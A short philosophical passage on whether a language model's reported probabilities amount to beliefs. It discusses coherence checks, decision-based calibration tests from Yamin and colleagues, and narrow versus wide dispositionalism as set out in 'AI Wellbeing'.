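A spreadsheet with coherent credences for the beagle and the dog, and the formula for conditioning, can pass every check about Anna. It will never break the entailment rule, and its credence in a claim will never fall after it is given a true consequence of that claim, but few people would say that it believes anything. A language model that passed such checks on a vast range of subjects would be much more impressive, but it might have learned to imitate a coherent person's answers. Keeling and Street report that developers already worry about this with models that appear well calibrated.

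Checking decisions as well as probabilities makes imitation a less satisfying explanation. Yamin and colleagues set two requirements. First, once we know the probability a model has reported, its decisions shouldn't help us predict the outcome any better. If it gives two patients the same probability of a disease but tends to treat the one who has it, its decisions use information that its reported probability leaves out. Second, its decisions should change in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. The second requirement is needed because an agent that reported and acted at random would meet the first.

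A model could pass all of these tests and still be wrong about Anna, since coherent credences can be badly inaccurate. The tests also wouldn't settle whether the belief belonged to the model or to a single conversation, or whether belief requires consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes a narrow dispositionalism, which leaves out conscious experience, from a wide version, which includes dispositions to have it. A model that passed every test might have beliefs on the narrow version, but its probabilities and decisions alone couldn't show that it had beliefs on the wide one.
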